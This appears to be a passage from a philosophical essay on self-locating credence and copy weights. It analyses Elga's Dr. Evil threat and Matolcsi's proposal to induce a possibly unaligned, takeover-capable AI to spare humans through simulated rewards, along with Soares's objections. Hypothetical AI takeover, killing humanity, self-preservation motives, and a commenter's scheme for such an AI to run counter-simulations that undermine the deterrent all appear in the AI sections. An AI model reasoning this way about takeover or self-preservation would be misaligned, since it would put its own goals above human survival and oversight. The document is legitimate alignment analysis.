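Premise 2 contains the copy weights. Let p be the weight on being the duplicate, C what surrendering would cost Dr. Evil, and T what defiance would cost the duplicate. Surrendering has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and defying has an expected cost of pT, so surrendering is better when

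p > C/(C + T)

If the duplicate has more to lose, a smaller weight is enough:

| T as a multiple of C | Surrender if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

If torture is a hundred times as bad as giving up his plans, Dr. Evil should surrender unless he gives being Dr. Evil at least a hundred times as much weight as being the duplicate. People with different weights can therefore agree that he should surrender. But a large enough threat guarantees agreement across every permitted distribution only if the duplicate's weight has a lower limit above zero. If the smallest permitted weight is 0.01, every permitted distribution favors surrender once torture is more than 99 times as bad as giving up the plans. If the smallest is 0.0001, torture has to be more than 9,999 times as bad. If the weight can be zero, no finite threat is large enough.

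Elga's first step, that Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is, rules out a p of zero but not a p of one in a billion. So unless something sets a positive lower limit on p, defying the Force can be rational whatever finite loss it threatens. Reading p as a caring weight makes this easier to accept in one way, because someone who cares only about Dr. Evil's plans makes no mistake about the facts by defying. It also makes it harder to accept, because he may be the person in the lab, and his indifference to the duplicate won't reduce the pain of the torture.

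The Force could also make more duplicates. If there are m duplicates and Dr. Evil gets r times as much weight as each one, surrendering is better when mT is greater than rC. If T equals C and r is 1,000, the Force needs more than 1,000 duplicates. But if the duplicates together get a fixed share of the weight, making more of them doesn't affect whether surrendering is better.

Elga stipulates that the Force never lies, so the duplicate's existence isn't in doubt. A real recipient of such a message would have to assign some probability q to its being true. Ignoring any effect of the number of people on q, his credence in being the duplicate would be qp, and he should surrender only if qp is above C/(C + T). If q is 0.01 and p is 1/2, T has to be more than 199 times C. Proof that the Force can duplicate people could raise q but wouldn't change p.

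### Would a simulated reward persuade an AI?

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes an offer, rather than a threat, to an AI that might take over the world and kill everyone because its goals conflict with ours. Matolcsi proposes that if people instead build a superintelligent AI that shares their goals, they should later run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI.

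When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does. If it binds itself to leave people alive and free on Earth for at least a billion years, they give it ten planets in the real universe. It has to do this before becoming clever enough to find out whether it is simulated. If it harms people, it gets a computer to run on at best. The argument that a real AI would then spare people has these steps:

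1. People who succeed will run many such simulations and pay the reward.
2. A young AI that has taken over can't tell whether it is in one of them.
3. More AIs in this position are simulated than real.
4. So an AI in this position should think it is probably simulated.
5. Sparing people costs a real AI one planet and earns a simulated AI ten.
6. So the AI should spare people.

Step 4 turns the numbers of simulated and real AIs into credences. Suppose the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible, so that ten planets are worth ten times as much to it as one. If s is its credence that it is in one of these simulations, it should spare people when 10s > 1 − s, or s > 1/11. If its world contains a million simulated AIs for each real one, a real AI would have to be given more than ten million times the weight of a simulated one to reverse the choice.

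Matolcsi notes in passing that simple counting may not be valid in an infinite universe, but suggests that the simulators could use physical planets with fake skies instead of computers. It is hard to see why an AI on such a planet should count for less than one on Earth. This suggestion weakens the case for rules that discount computer simulations, but if an AI may choose any weights, it doesn't give the AI a reason to weight the two planets equally.

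However, the real and simulated AIs might not be in the same world. Suppose that if people succeed, there are a million simulated AIs and no real takeover, and that if they fail, there is one real AI and no simulations. Within each world, all the copies face the same terms, so their relative weights don't matter. The probability of success, a, does matter, and so does whether the number of copies should affect it.

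If the AI uses self-sampling and counts only these AIs, it should spare people when a is above 1/11. If it uses self-indication, the threshold is about one in ten million. Matolcsi says that if success turns out to have been very unlikely, the simulators can compensate by running more simulations. That works under self-indication, but under this form of self-sampling, a billion simulations would persuade the AI no more than one would.

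### Soares's objections

Before Matolcsi's post, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares had argued that clever simulation schemes wouldn't persuade a superintelligent AI to spare people. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Soares says that neither the simulations nor their number do any work. An AI that cares about the universe beyond its own experiences can compare what each policy would earn. If P is the total number of planets that successful people would pay, sparing people is the better policy when

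aP > 1 − a

A million payments of ten planets have the same effect here as a single payment of ten million planets. Matolcsi agrees, but would still run many simulations in case the AI reasons from how likely it is to be simulated. So for an AI that wants paperclips wherever they are, the proposal needs a probability of success and a large enough payment, but no copy weights.

Soares doubts that the amount offered would be large enough. Matolcsi's proposal can also be understood as a trade between quantum branches where people succeed and branches where they fail. Soares points out that being 20% confident of success isn't the same as thinking that people succeed in 20% of branches. The outcome might already be practically settled, even though people don't know what it is. If success required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the successful branches would have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the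 total weight. People in those branches would have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets for every planet spared.

This objection doesn't depend on how an AI distributes credence over its copies. In the quantum version, the weights are the squared amplitudes, and the disagreement is about how large they are. Matolcsi thinks 2⁻⁷⁵ is far too low, because small accidents over several years could change who works on the problem and what they achieve. Branches that split off earlier could also contribute. Soares agrees that earlier branches have better odds, but says their survivors would have many more lost civilizations to rescue.

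Soares also objected that survivors couldn't tell which of the countless possible AIs really existed, so they would spread the resources they offered too thinly. He withdrew this objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi, because the simulators could look for a real civilization in their own region that was about to launch such an AI and use that as their sample. Soares still thinks this amounts to selling people to whichever aliens want to buy them, so those people's future would more likely be weird than nice.

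A further problem concerns what simulators want. Soares sees no particular reason to expect them to reward an AI for being kind to people. Matolcsi replies that our successful descendants would be among the most obvious candidates to simulate this moment in history. To compare these views, let R be the AI's credence that it is real, G its credence that its simulators would pay ten planets for sparing people, and H its credence that they would pay ten for killing them. It should spare people if

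10G > R + 10H

Simulators who reward neither act don't appear in this formula, because an AI that wants only real planets has nothing to gain or lose from them. The problem is simulators with the opposite preference. If G and H are equal, the possible rewards cancel and the AI should take the planet, even if it is 99% confident that it is simulated. If R is 1%, G has to exceed H by more than a tenth of a percentage point for the AI not to take the planet.

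Equal copy weights can't provide that difference, since they contain no information about what sort of simulators exist. Greene estimates simulators' motives from our own interest in research and entertainment, and thinks we should consider research simulations at least as probable as entertainment ones. Researchers would also need many runs to study what might have happened, while one may be enough for entertainment. Greene admits that the motives of advanced simulators are hard to predict. Matolcsi's post may be better evidence, since it shows that at least one person wants to give such rewards. But other commenters doubt that anyone today can bind people in the distant future to give them.

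One commenter suggests that if the AI wiped people out, it could try to change the numbers too, by running simulations in which AIs like it simply pursue their goals. Suppose people have a one in a thousand chance of success and would then run a million simulations. If the AI almost always wins, about 100,000 simulations of its own would leave its younger self only 1% confident that people were simulating it, well below the 1/11 needed. Matolcsi replies that rewarding the simulated AIs takes far more resources than running the simulations, and that people who want to save the Earth might offer larger rewards than the AI would.

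### What holds whatever the weights

The three decisions about belief, surrender and sparing people can tolerate very different changes in the weights. The following figures assume 30 billion simulated minds for each unsimulated one in the first case, one duplicate and a T of 100 times C in the second, and a million simulated AIs for each real one in the same world in the third:

| Conclusion | Combined weight the copies need | Conclusion fails if each original outweighs each copy by more than |
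|---|---|---|
| You are more likely simulated than not | 1/2 | 30 billion to 1 |
| Dr. Evil should surrender | 1/101 | 100 to 1 |
| The AI should spare people | 1/11 | 10 million to 1 |

If we could show that no original may count for more than a thousand times as much as a copy, the first and third conclusions would hold for all the permitted weights, so we wouldn't need to show that the weights should be equal. The second conclusion wouldn't hold for all of them. But we would need to justify the limit, and the rule against weights that depend on chance events doesn't do that.

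No limit is needed when one act is better for every copy. Bostrom says that even someone convinced of being simulated should keep planning for tomorrow and studying the world as usual. If planning benefits both simulated and unsimulated people, they can decide to plan without knowing which they are. Bostrom also speculates that simulators might reward or punish people on moral grounds, which would give everyone who might be simulated a selfish reason to behave well. Unlike the case for planning, that reason depends on the weights and on a guess about the simulators' morals.

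Cases where an original loses almost nothing by the act come close to this. Matolcsi considers an AI that cares only about its own survival, and suggests giving simulated AIs a 50% chance of survival if they spare people and at most 25% if they harm people unnecessarily. Suppose sparing people would lower a real AI's chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point. An AI should then spare them if it is more than about 0.4% confident that it is in such a simulation. If sparing people didn't lower a real AI's chance of survival at all, any positive credence would be enough.

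Arguments about one's location also work when a physical process determined that location. Suppose that instead of making a duplicate, the Force tosses a fair coin while Dr. Evil sleeps and moves him to the replica battlestation if it lands heads. Only one Dr. Evil exists however the coin lands, so he should be 50% confident that he is in the replica. If torture would be worse than giving up his plans, he should surrender, and Adlam could accept this argument.

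Conditional versions of the arguments also survive. If Dr. Evil cares equally about himself and the duplicate, and torture would be worse for the duplicate than surrender would be for him, he should surrender. Similarly, an AI that values paperclips wherever they are made should spare people if it can expect enough paperclips in return. These versions are about what an agent should do given its values, but the simulation argument ends with a claim about what to believe, and a preference can't replace the premise missing from that step. If you care equally about all minds like yours, and know that almost all of them are simulated, you have good reason to choose policies that suit simulated minds, even if you aren't confident that you are one of them.
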